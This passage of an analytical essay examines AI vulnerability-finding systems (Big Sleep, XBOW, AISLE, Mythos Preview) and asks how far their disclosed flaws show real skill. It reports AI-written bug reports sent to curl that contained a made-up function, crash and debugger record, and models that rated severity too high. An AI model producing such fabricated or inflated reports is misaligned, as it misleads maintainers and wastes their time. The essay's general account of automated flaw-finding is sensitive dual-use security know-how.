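To collect their prizes, the finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the awards, and the other three did within about six weeks. DARPA promised to publish the challenges and the contest data, but to withhold details of real flaws until maintainers had dealt with them.

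Unlike a zero-day, a cyber reasoning system still works after it is published, and adversaries can run it too. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools could give attackers an advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but respond that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, and that defenders gain if they find the flaws first. Defenders gain only where people install the patches.

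For the first months, the public release of the seven systems helped defenders and attackers less than it appeared to. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them, mainly because they depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Trail of Bits was an exception because it had also released a version for laptops. Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, then built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary machines, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, took it on in April 2026. The framework makes the systems practical for both volunteer maintainers and criminals to use.

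The United States lost nothing by revealing the planted flaws, which existed only in altered copies, but it may have lost something by revealing the real ones. When the finalists reported flaws in Android and Linux, any intelligence service, including an American one, that had been secretly using one of those flaws lost the use of it. Whether this happened is not public. The larger loss was a lead in automated flaw-finding, though that lead was probably short because the main ingredients were already for sale.

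Publishing these systems also weakens later evidence of skill. A group that would once have needed years and millions of dollars to build such a system can now download seven of them and pay for computing and models. If it then announces a hundred flaws, that is weaker evidence of its own skill than the same announcement would have been in 2023.

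## Google's Big Sleep and two SQLite flaws

After Team Atlanta's contest system found an unplanted flaw in SQLite in August 2024, Google tried its own system, Big Sleep, on the same database engine. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind, which builds the company's AI models, and Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in software from Google and other companies. No organizer supervised this test or counted what Big Sleep missed, so outsiders know only what Google published and what they can test for themselves.

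### Starting from an old repair

Big Sleep is a language model connected to tools that human researchers also use. These include a code browser, which looks up parts of a program's source code, and a debugger, which runs the program on a chosen input and shows where it stops. The 2024 test used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model.

The team used variant analysis, which starts from an earlier fix and looks for similar mistakes that the fix missed. Attackers do this by hand, and Google Project Zero repeatedly saw them exploit flaws similar to ones that vendors had already patched. The method also suits a language model because it gives the model a specific suspicion to check instead of an open-ended search. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and discarded the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the model a change and the programmer's note on it, and asked for related problems in the current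 code.

In the run that succeeded, the change was large and the model started with a vague idea about how SQLite handled the conditions in a query. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from that copy of SQLite. The model then searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new query, which crashed the program. The bug that caused the crash was slightly different from the one the model had been trying to trigger. SQLite uses the number −1 to stand for a row's identifier where a column number would normally go. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote data before the start of the memory reserved for it. After the crash, the model explained the cause accurately.

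SQLite's developers received the report in early October 2024 and fixed the flaw the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so users were never at risk. Anyone can still reproduce the crash by building SQLite from the source code that preceded the fix and running the one-line query that Google published. Google's claim that the flaw was exploitable is harder to check because the company published no exploit. In the copy that Big Sleep tested, an internal check stopped the program before the faulty write could do any damage. The team found that without this check, the write corrupts a memory address that the program uses next, which it called "a likely exploitable condition".

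The team also published excerpts from the model's log, which is more than most companies reveal about how their systems find flaws. But Google selected the excerpts, and they come from one successful run. Google did not publish how many changes the model reviewed, how many runs failed or how many false alarms the model raised.

The team tested whether older methods would have found the flaw by running a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, but it did not find it. The usual public fuzzing setups had missed the flaw because they either left out the affected feature or contained an older version of it. The team acknowledged that its fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and thought that one built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

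### Five claims in one announcement

Google made a much bolder claim the next summer. In *A summer of security*, Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced that Big Sleep had discovered a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which only hostile hackers had known about. He wrote that Google had predicted the flaw's imminent use and "cut it off beforehand", and that he believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. His account contains at least five claims, and outsiders can check some of them much more fully than others.

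| Claim | Public evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw existed | Faulty code and an explanation of it | Yes |
| SQLite fixed it | The code change and version 3.50.2 | Yes |
| An AI system found it | A credit line that Google wrote | No |
| Attackers already had it | None | No |
| An attack was imminent | None | No |

SQLite stored a column's position as a number no higher than 32,767. In certain queries with more columns than that, the position became negative, and SQLite read and wrote memory in the wrong place. Google published this explanation, with the code, on August 25, 2025, about six weeks after the announcement. In *SQLite*, Coopersmith (2025) shared it with a security mailing list. Readers can confirm the flaw by building an older version with its internal checks turned on and running such a query, which makes a check fail.

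The fix is public too, and anyone can read it in the code, although SQLite and Google disagree about the dates. SQLite dates the fix to June 27 and the release to June 28. Google's explanation dates the report to June 28 and the fix to June 30. If SQLite's fix date and Google's report date are both right, the flaw was fixed a day before Google reported it.

Walker also called the flaw critical, but Google's own experts scored it 7.2 out of 10 in the CVE record, which counts as high. Critical starts at 9. The Linux vendor Red Hat, in *CVE-2025-6965*, rated it "Important rather than Critical" because an attacker needs fairly special conditions to trigger it. SQLite's developers argue that most CVE records about their software describe bugs of little consequence, because the attacker must already be able to run arbitrary database commands, and few applications allow that. They describe this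 flaw as a read past the end of an array, which seems too mild because Google's explanation also includes a write.

The evidence that an AI system found the flaw is weaker than it was in 2024. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident center, keeps a copy of the CVE record, *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025). Google's credit line in that record lists the finder as "Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Walker credited the discovery to the agent. Both could be fair descriptions of the same work, but Google published no log this time, so outsiders can't tell how Stolyarov and the agent divided it.

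The only source for the last two claims is a short account from a Google spokesperson in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, had found traces of somebody preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately tell which flaw it was. The group passed these limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Google would not identify the hackers or describe the clues. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

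If the traces did not identify the flaw, this account does not explain how Google could tell that Big Sleep had found the same one the hackers had. Perhaps the traces included part of an exploit that worked on the old version of SQLite and failed on the new one, which would be strong evidence. Without such evidence, Big Sleep may have found a different flaw, and the hackers may still be able to use theirs.

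The claim about an imminent attack is harder still to test, because a foiled attack has no victims. SecurityWeek observed that the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, contained no SQLite flaws, though the list is incomplete. In April 2026, according to CIRCL's copy of the record, CISA assessed CVE-2025-6965 as having a proof of concept, a step below active exploitation. We would expect this assessment whether Google had stopped an attack in time or nobody had been about to attack.

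Even if Google's account is true, "cut it off" is too strong. Thousands of programs contain their own copies of SQLite, and each maker has to ship the fix separately. The US National Vulnerability Database lists Apple's operating systems as affected in all versions before 26, which Apple released in September 2025. A Siemens product for controlling access to industrial equipment was also affected. Healey's figures on slow patching suggest that hackers with a working exploit could have kept using it against such targets for months.

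Neither news outlet reports why Google withheld its intelligence. Google probably did so because hackers who learned which traces had given them away would stop leaving them. Disclosure could therefore ruin Google's way of detecting them, whereas the flaw had already lost most of its value. This is a good reason for secrecy, but a company with weak evidence could give the same one. Google could have shown the traces privately to CISA or a rival security firm and let it vouch for the claim, but neither outlet reports that it did.

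### How far the tip narrowed the search

Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence business, gave the best public clue to what Big Sleep had to work with. To show how much labor the agent had saved, she wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) that a person doing its job would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to locate the vulnerability. If the task was to compare two versions, Big Sleep was examining the differences between them, which are usually a small part of a program. Systems in DARPA's final had similar help with about half of the planted flaws.

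Because of the tip, the team also knew there was something to find. Someone who searches a well-tested program without a tip has to decide when to give up, and may spend weeks on candidate findings that turn out to be false. The hackers' traces gave Google's team a reason to keep going and perhaps a way to rule out candidates that didn't fit. The July 2025 find therefore shows that Big Sleep could help experts locate a flaw they already had good reason to believe existed. It provides very little evidence of how often the agent would find one unaided. The 2024 find is better evidence of that, although people had also chosen the program and the changes to review in that case.

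### The public list and the count for 2026

Later findings make it easier to judge whether Big Sleep can discover flaws unaided. A few weeks after the July announcement, Google published a first batch of 20 Big Sleep findings. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* describes flaws in a multimedia framework, printer software, a JavaScript engine and other programs, with impact ratings from low to high. At first, outsiders could check almost nothing about them. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Google was keeping the details confidential under its usual disclosure procedure and would eventually share them on a public issue tracker.

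Since July 2025, Project Zero has partly made up for this waiting period by publishing the recipient, product, date and deadline for each flaw it reports, while keeping the flaw itself secret. On November 3, 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* list included several flaws in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Readers can now tell whether Project Zero is waiting for repairs or has found nothing, and Apple could object if it had received no such report. The list has no column for the finder, however, so it can't be used to count Big Sleep's results.

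Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero will cut its 90-day disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Outsiders will be able to check Project Zero's claims sooner, and maintainers will have less time to fix flaws.

The latest count for Big Sleep covers only V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, Project Zero's fuzzer for JavaScript engines. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25 percent overlap in the specific bugs reported. Comparing specific bug reports tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60 percent. On either figure, each tool found many flaws that the other could not.

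These numbers show that Big Sleep found more than Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for the target, although in 2024 the team had expected such a fuzzer to do at least as well. The comparison may favor Big Sleep somewhat, since a fuzzer that has run on the same code for years has already found the bugs that are easiest for it to find. It is still much better evidence than a list of successes, because both tools searched the same program over the same period. It also involves no tip from threat intelligence.

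According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome 149 and 150 contained fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. That total doesn't measure Big Sleep's work, because outside researchers, fuzzers and a newer AI system that the Chrome team built in early 2026 all contributed to Chrome's bug reports. Big Sleep and CodeMender, a DeepMind tool that repairs flaws, check new Chrome code every day, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Google promises to document every security bug that reaches the main public version of Chrome, but the promise doesn't cover bugs stopped earlier, so some of the most useful work is the hardest for outsiders to verify.

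### What Google gave up

Google does not sell exploits or use them to break into other people's systems, so it lost almost nothing by reporting either SQLite flaw. Even a criminal could not have used the first flaw against anyone unless Google had kept quiet until SQLite released the faulty code. Google also had reason to want both flaws fixed, because it builds SQLite into Android and Chrome. By its own count, it ships about 1,700 outside components to users in some form with Chrome and related projects. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* credits Big Sleep and CodeMender with helping to protect the company's own systems.

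The disclosures were also a chance for publicity. Walker's post came out shortly before the summer's two big hacker conferences and promoted several other Google security tools, and Joyce was writing in a newsletter for cloud customers. Google would have gained from the disclosures even if nobody had drawn any conclusion about how well its AI can hack. They are good, checkable evidence that the flaws were real, but no sacrifice by Google makes them more credible.

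One or two flaws in SQLite are weak evidence of unusual skill. Project Zero employs some of the world's best bug hunters, who could have found them without AI. Finding flaws has also become easier for everyone. By March 2026 the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and in May Google reported that hackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Rowe 2026, *Google Reports a First*). Finding forty-five flaws in six months, in a program that Google has fuzzed for years, is stronger evidence.

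Google's July 2025 announcement did put its source at risk. The hackers might have put the patch down to chance, but the announcement revealed that Google had seen their preparations. That risk doesn't make the story more believable, because a company that had invented the hackers would have had no source to endanger. Spence's condition for a credible signal is that sending it hurts a bluffer more than an honest company, and here the reverse is true.

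Google's reputation is a better reason to believe its claim. The company sells threat intelligence, so it would suffer if a former employee or a competitor exposed an invented plot. That risk makes the claim more credible, much as tied hands do in Fearon's account, and Google is therefore unlikely to have made the plot up. Its reputation is weaker evidence that the attack was imminent, because Google named no target or date that anyone could prove wrong.

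## XBOW, AISLE and the same flaws found by several parties

Google already had a reputation for finding flaws. XBOW and AISLE were young companies that used disclosed flaws to build one, so their records are a better test of whether disclosures can be used to tell strong finders from weak ones.

### First place on a leaderboard

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other companies and ranks the people who send in reports. XBOW, a startup, entered its AI system, which attacks websites to find flaws that their owners can fix. By June 2025 the system was first in the US ranking, and in August XBOW (2025) announced that the system was first worldwide. The targets were live sites whose source code XBOW could not see. The sites' owners, who had no interest in making XBOW look good, decided whether each report was valid.

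The ranking adds up points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher gains 7 points when a program accepts a report, and 10 to 50 more if it pays a bounty, depending on how the bounty compares with the program's average. The researcher loses 5 points for a report that does not apply and 10 for spam, but loses no points for a report that the program files as informative or for most duplicates.

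These rules favor volume. A careful researcher who sends 100 reports and has them all accepted earns 700 points before bounties. A machine that sends 1,000 and has 400 accepted earns 2,800, if the other 600 don't reduce its score. HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and it added two scores that average the points per report and per bounty. XBOW's first place shows that it found many valid flaws, but not that it could find harder ones than the people ranked below it.

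XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results behind the US ranking. Of nearly 1,060 reports, programs had fixed the flaws in 130 and accepted another 303. They had rejected 209 as informative, 208 as duplicates and 36 as not applicable, and 158 were still waiting for a decision. Programs had therefore accepted about 49 percent of the reports they had decided on. XBOW also writes in the post that program owners confirmed every submission, which is inconsistent with these figures.

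Some outsiders interviewed for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* thought that XBOW had mostly found low-impact bugs. XBOW's severity figures are weak evidence against this. Programs rated 885 of its reports from one 90-day period, 296 of them as high or critical and only 65 as low, but they had accepted only about half that many reports in total, so many of the rated reports must have been duplicates, rejected or undecided.

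XBOW says the system is fully autonomous and needs no human input. But its staff reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required, and helped read the programs' rules and choose targets. Automatic checks tested each finding before the staff saw it. For example, if the system reported that an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser, a check opened the page in a real browser to see whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, credited its success to such fixed checks and warned against trusting a language model's claim that a flaw exists, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. The 49 percent is what remained after the automatic checks and the staff review. XBOW did not publish how many candidate findings were rejected at either stage.

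### Twelve out of twelve

AISLE, a company of a few dozen people in Prague, tackled the harder target of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of the world's internet traffic and that experts have studied for decades. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL (2026) published 12 vulnerabilities and credited AISLE's staff with reporting all of them. It rated one high, one moderate and ten low. AISLE's staff wrote or helped write the fixes for five. By AISLE's own count, which includes its earlier finds, it was credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 CVE numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this count approvingly in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

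AISLE's disclosure of these twelve flaws is stronger evidence of skill than XBOW's ranking. The maintainers confirmed each flaw, anyone can read the faulty code and the fix, and other finders were free to search the same library. Only one other finder, a researcher at the firm Metadust, reported any of the twelve, a month after AISLE did. The disclosures therefore distinguished AISLE from nearly everyone else in January.

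They did so for only a few months. OpenSSL's April advisory lists seven flaws and credits AISLE for five, but other people had reported two of those five first. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, counts all five when he writes that AISLE discovered 20 of the 23 flaws in three consecutive releases (Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*). AISLE probably did find all five independently, but it was the first to report at most 18 of the 23.

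Fort also compares AISLE with Anthropic using the April advisory, which credits AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one. But OpenSSL's June advisory, which lists 18 flaws, credits seven to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic and two to AISLE's staff. Neither count measures skill well, because outsiders don't know how hard each company was looking. The credits to Bhabani Sankar Das, for whom OpenSSL lists no employer, are more telling. Das reported three of the June flaws, one more than AISLE, and two of the nine in August. By the summer, then, a person with no listed employer could produce the kind of evidence that had made AISLE stand out in January.

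### Small models that knew where to look

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organizations, and presented several flaws the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes testing whether much cheaper models could detect the same flaws. He gave eight models the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, along with some context about where the function's input came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

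A second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was much harder because it depends on how very large numbers wrap around to negative ones. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, and another, Kimi K2, worked out most of it. The other six did worse. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labeled the OpenBSD code secure.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested each model on the repaired version three times. Among the six models with a full set of runs, 12 of 18 answers were false alarms, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* took this as a sign of terrible specificity, meaning the models could not tell safe code from unsafe code.

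False alarms are a minor problem when a model examines one function, but they add up when it searches a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 100 false alarms, so about one warning in eleven is real. If it wrongly flags two-thirds of the rest, the rate at which these models flagged the repaired function, it produces 6,660 false alarms. That rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because it comes from a single function and a prompt that encouraged the models to look for flaws.

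Fort had given the models the right function, sometimes with a hint, such as to consider wraparound. He acknowledges that the results are therefore an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the skeptics' arguments, makes the same criticism and notes how widely skeptics had cited the test. The essay is right that the test doesn't show small models matching Mythos. Fort replied in the comments that people should not confuse these "toy experiments" with what AISLE had found in real software. The OpenSSL record is much better evidence, because AISLE also had to do the searching.

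Fort concludes that the advantage in this field lies in the system built around the model to choose where to look and filter the results. AISLE sells such a system, so he has an interest in this view, though the test gives it some support. Models can now recognize a flaw very cheaply when shown the right twenty lines, but a newcomer who only rents a model still has to find those lines and discard the false alarms.

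### Rediscovery before and after AI

The value of a secret flaw depends on how likely others are to rediscover it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and that outsiders found about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got higher figures in *Taking Stock*, which used more than 4,300 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities within a year. Part of the difference probably comes from the samples, since flaws in public bug trackers are likely to be easier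 to find than those in a professional's private collection.

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching for flaws, using much weaker tools than today's. OpenSSL's advisories allow a rough comparison for 2026 because they name everyone who reported a flaw before it became public.

| OpenSSL advisory | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 12 | 1 | 8% |
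| April 2026 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| June 2026 | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 9 | 4 | 44% |

AISLE reported one of the April flaws on January 6 and supplied the fix. Gaynor, at Anthropic, reported the same flaw on March 10, 63 days later, and OpenSSL published it on April 7 with credit to both. Six parties reported another flaw between February 13 and March 30, including a university researcher, a team at the Chinese company Tencent and AISLE, which reported it last. Four parties reported a third flaw within six days. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity suspects that other parties also found several flaws that maintainers appear to have patched before Anthropic reported them.

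The advisories don't show how many of these finders used AI. Many of them probably did, and if they gave similar models the same code, they would tend to find the same mistakes. Stenberg (2026), curl's maintainer, gives this explanation for the duplicates he receives in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. On HackerOne, XBOW had nearly half as many duplicates as accepted reports.

The 34 flaws in the last three advisories waited an average of 64 days between the first report and publication, and in that time a second finder turned up for 13 of them. If that rate held for a year, second finders would find about 94 percent of the flaws. This figure is extreme, and nobody should apply it to software in general, because it comes from one library that many people were searching at once and leaves out flaws that no one has reported, which may be much harder to find.

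### What a kept flaw is now worth

In the invented example of strong and weak finders, keeping a flaw was worth $2,000 to its finder, a strong finder spent $1,000 to find one, and passing as strong by disclosing 100 flaws was worth $1,000,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Suppose now that a flaw kept for a year is worth $2,000 if it is still secret and nothing if somebody else has reported it. If the yearly rediscovery rate is r, a finder who discloses today gives up an expected v = $2,000 × (1 − r). A weak finder then loses by copying the strong one only if each flaw costs it more than $10,000 − v to find.

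| Yearly rediscovery | Value given up per flaw | Strong finder's cost for 100 flaws | A weak finder stays out if a flaw costs it more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | $1,886 | $288,600 | $8,114 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, upper figure) | $1,600 | $260,000 | $8,400 |
| 94% (OpenSSL, 2026) | $120 | $112,000 | $9,880 |

At the highest rate, the strong finder gives up $12,000 by disclosing 100 flaws, compared with $188,600 at RAND's rate. Such a disclosure is poor evidence of resolve, but it can still be evidence of skill, because the threshold in the last column changes by less than $2,000. Cheaper flaw-finding is a greater threat to the signal, since a weak finder that spends only $5,000 per flaw can send the same signal at every rate in the table.

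A high rate of rediscovery also gives finders less excuse for staying silent, because rivals will probably report the same flaw within months and get the credit. If AISLE had withheld its January 6 find until mid-March, OpenSSL would have listed Anthropic first.

### Who pays for the checking

A file that crashes a program takes minutes to test, but a long report without one can take a maintainer hours to check. With language models, such reports took almost no effort to write. Stenberg's slides show one about curl in which the supposedly faulty function, the crash and the debugger record were all made up.

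The bounty made such reports profitable. If a program pays $500 for a flaw and a report costs five cents to generate, the sender profits as long as more than one report in 10,000 succeeds. The sender doesn't need to know anything about security, and the maintainer has to deal with all the reports that fail.

Stenberg tried several ways to deter false reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne's penalty points likewise deter only people who want to keep their accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He finally removed the reward, and the bounty that curl had run with HackerOne since 2019 ended on January 31, 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties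 program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Even then, some of the AI-assisted reports were good. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to an article quoted by Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. By October 2026 his complaint had changed, because curl was getting few false reports and large numbers of competent ones. Ending the bounty may have driven off the worst senders, but the models had also improved, and it's impossible to tell from curl's experience how much each contributed. The new reports take hours to days each to handle, longer than the old ones, because someone has to understand them. They rarely include a fix, and many describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability. In Stenberg's experience, AI is still poor at telling the two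 apart.

Others who receive vulnerability reports describe the same pressure. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, estimates that good and bad submissions have both increased about tenfold, and argues that the queues are failing because they were designed never to miss a real flaw (Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*). A Linux Foundation survey found that the largest open-source projects get the highest number of worthless AI submissions and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

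Senders now do some of the sorting. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff and tools reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which six open-source projects then received privately (Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Maintainers have also begun to run the tools themselves. curl uses AI to analyze its code and review changes, and AISLE says its analyzer checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl.

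Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the programming language Go, draws a more radical conclusion in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that maintainers used to owe outside researchers a prompt answer because the researchers supplied scarce insight and kept it confidential. Now, he says, anyone can run a model as good as almost any researcher, so a stranger's report is worth about as much as the raw output of the maintainer's own model. He makes an exception for reporters the maintainer already trusts. The duplicate reports at OpenSSL support his claim that easy finds are no longer scarce, but he probably goes too far for the hardest ones. AISLE says that some of its OpenSSL flaws had been in the code for over 25 years, and nobody else had reported most of the twelve in January.

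If Valsorda is right about trust, a company's past record earns it maintainers' attention, which a newcomer can't buy. OpenSSL's chief technology officer praised the quality of AISLE's reports, and Fort treats acceptance by maintainers as the measure that matters. It is a better measure than the number of reports sent, which is now very easy to increase.

### A name on an advisory

OpenSSL's twelve January credits list people, such as "Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)", and none mentions AI. The claim that an autonomous system made the discoveries comes from AISLE. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026), the record for the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found, likewise lists three people and their employers. AISLE, a rival in the same business, had found the flaw itself but still had to guess what Anthropic had used, writing that Gaynor was "likely using Mythos".

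Some later credits mention AI companies but don't show who picked the code to examine, who noticed the flaw, or who confirmed it. In June, OpenSSL credited Thai Duong of the firm Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". OpenSSL's August advisory twice credits Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI", which could mean that OpenAI provided a model, money or researchers.

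Finders also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in their work. A company that sells an AI system benefits from crediting it with work its experts did, while a bounty hunter who fears that a maintainer will reject anything from a chatbot has reason to hide using one, as curl's reporters did. Fort cites a UC Berkeley ranking that puts AISLE first in three of eight categories, but the ranking counts vulnerabilities that the public record attributes to AI agents, so any errors in those attributions also affect the ranking.

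The number of reports is somewhat better evidence. XBOW's 885 rated reports in 90 days come to almost ten a day, across a wide range of websites. A startup's staff could plausibly review that many, but they could hardly have found them all by hand. AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws over about four months are weaker evidence, because a team of excellent researchers might conceivably have found them with little help from AI. To rule that out, AISLE would have to publish complete logs of its searches or let an outsider watch the system run on code its staff had not seen.

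## Anthropic's Mythos Preview: thousands of claimed flaws and a small public sample

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. AISLE had named every flaw it counted in OpenSSL, but Anthropic's researchers described only a handful in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They withheld the rest because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities by then. The researchers acknowledged that these omissions made some of their claims difficult to verify, and they published hash commitments for some of the flaws they left out.

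Most outsiders could not test the model either. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to sell openly and gave it to about 50 organizations that run or maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

### A short prompt and a crash detector

To search for flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files, starting with the highest-rated, each with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. It then produced either a bug report with a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing. Another copy screened out reports of real but trivial bugs.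 Human reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

People still chose the programs, but unlike Google's team with Big Sleep, in most cases they didn't give the model an old fix or a tip to start from.

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer adds checks to a program and stops the program if it accesses memory it shouldn't. If the model's test file sets off one of these checks, the error is real, regardless of what the model wrote about it. Anthropic had used the same tool with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and sent Mozilla 112 reports of bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla issued CVE records for only 22 and rated 14 as high severity.

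A crash detector can show that a bug exists, but not that it matters for security. It also cannot detect logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because these don't make the program access forbidden memory. Carlini and colleagues concede that they cannot confirm logic errors nearly as reliably as memory errors.

Anthropic's best-known example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived so that the sender can resend the rest. OpenBSD's code for handling these reports, added in 1998, did not check one of the numbers in them. For 27 years, anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it by sending a report with an impossible value, but could not use the flaw to break in.

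Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for less than $20,000. This was the most serious flaw those runs found, and they also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so someone looking for a flaw this serious should have expected to pay closer to $20,000. When AISLE's founder later showed small models the faulty function, he skipped the search, which had accounted for most of Anthropic's spending.

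### From 198 reports to thousands

Anthropic based its claim of thousands of serious flaws on 198 of the model's reports that contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were similar, Anthropic had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

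In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, published by Tom's Hardware, Jon Martindale objected that 198 reviews were too few to support such a claim. But 198 reports are enough if they are drawn at random. If reviewers agreed on 89 percent of them, the rate for all the reports would probably lie between 84 and 93 percent, and that range would be almost the same for 2,000 reports as for 20,000.

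Anthropic sent the reviewers the most severe reports first instead of a random sample, and those reports may have been the clearest cases. Anthropic also paid the reviewers, and if they saw the model's rating before giving their own, they would have been inclined to agree with it. The 198 reviews also did not show whether maintainers, who know their own software best, would accept the ratings.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a larger check. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate findings, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to deserve a high or critical rating. If the 89 percent agreement from April had held, at least 1,559 would have kept such a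 rating.

Maintainers agreed less with the model's severity ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck reports that, among findings rated by both, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers may be too lenient about their own code, and these findings are not a random sample either. Still, each group of reviewers agreed with the model less than the one before, ending with the maintainers, who have the least connection to Anthropic.

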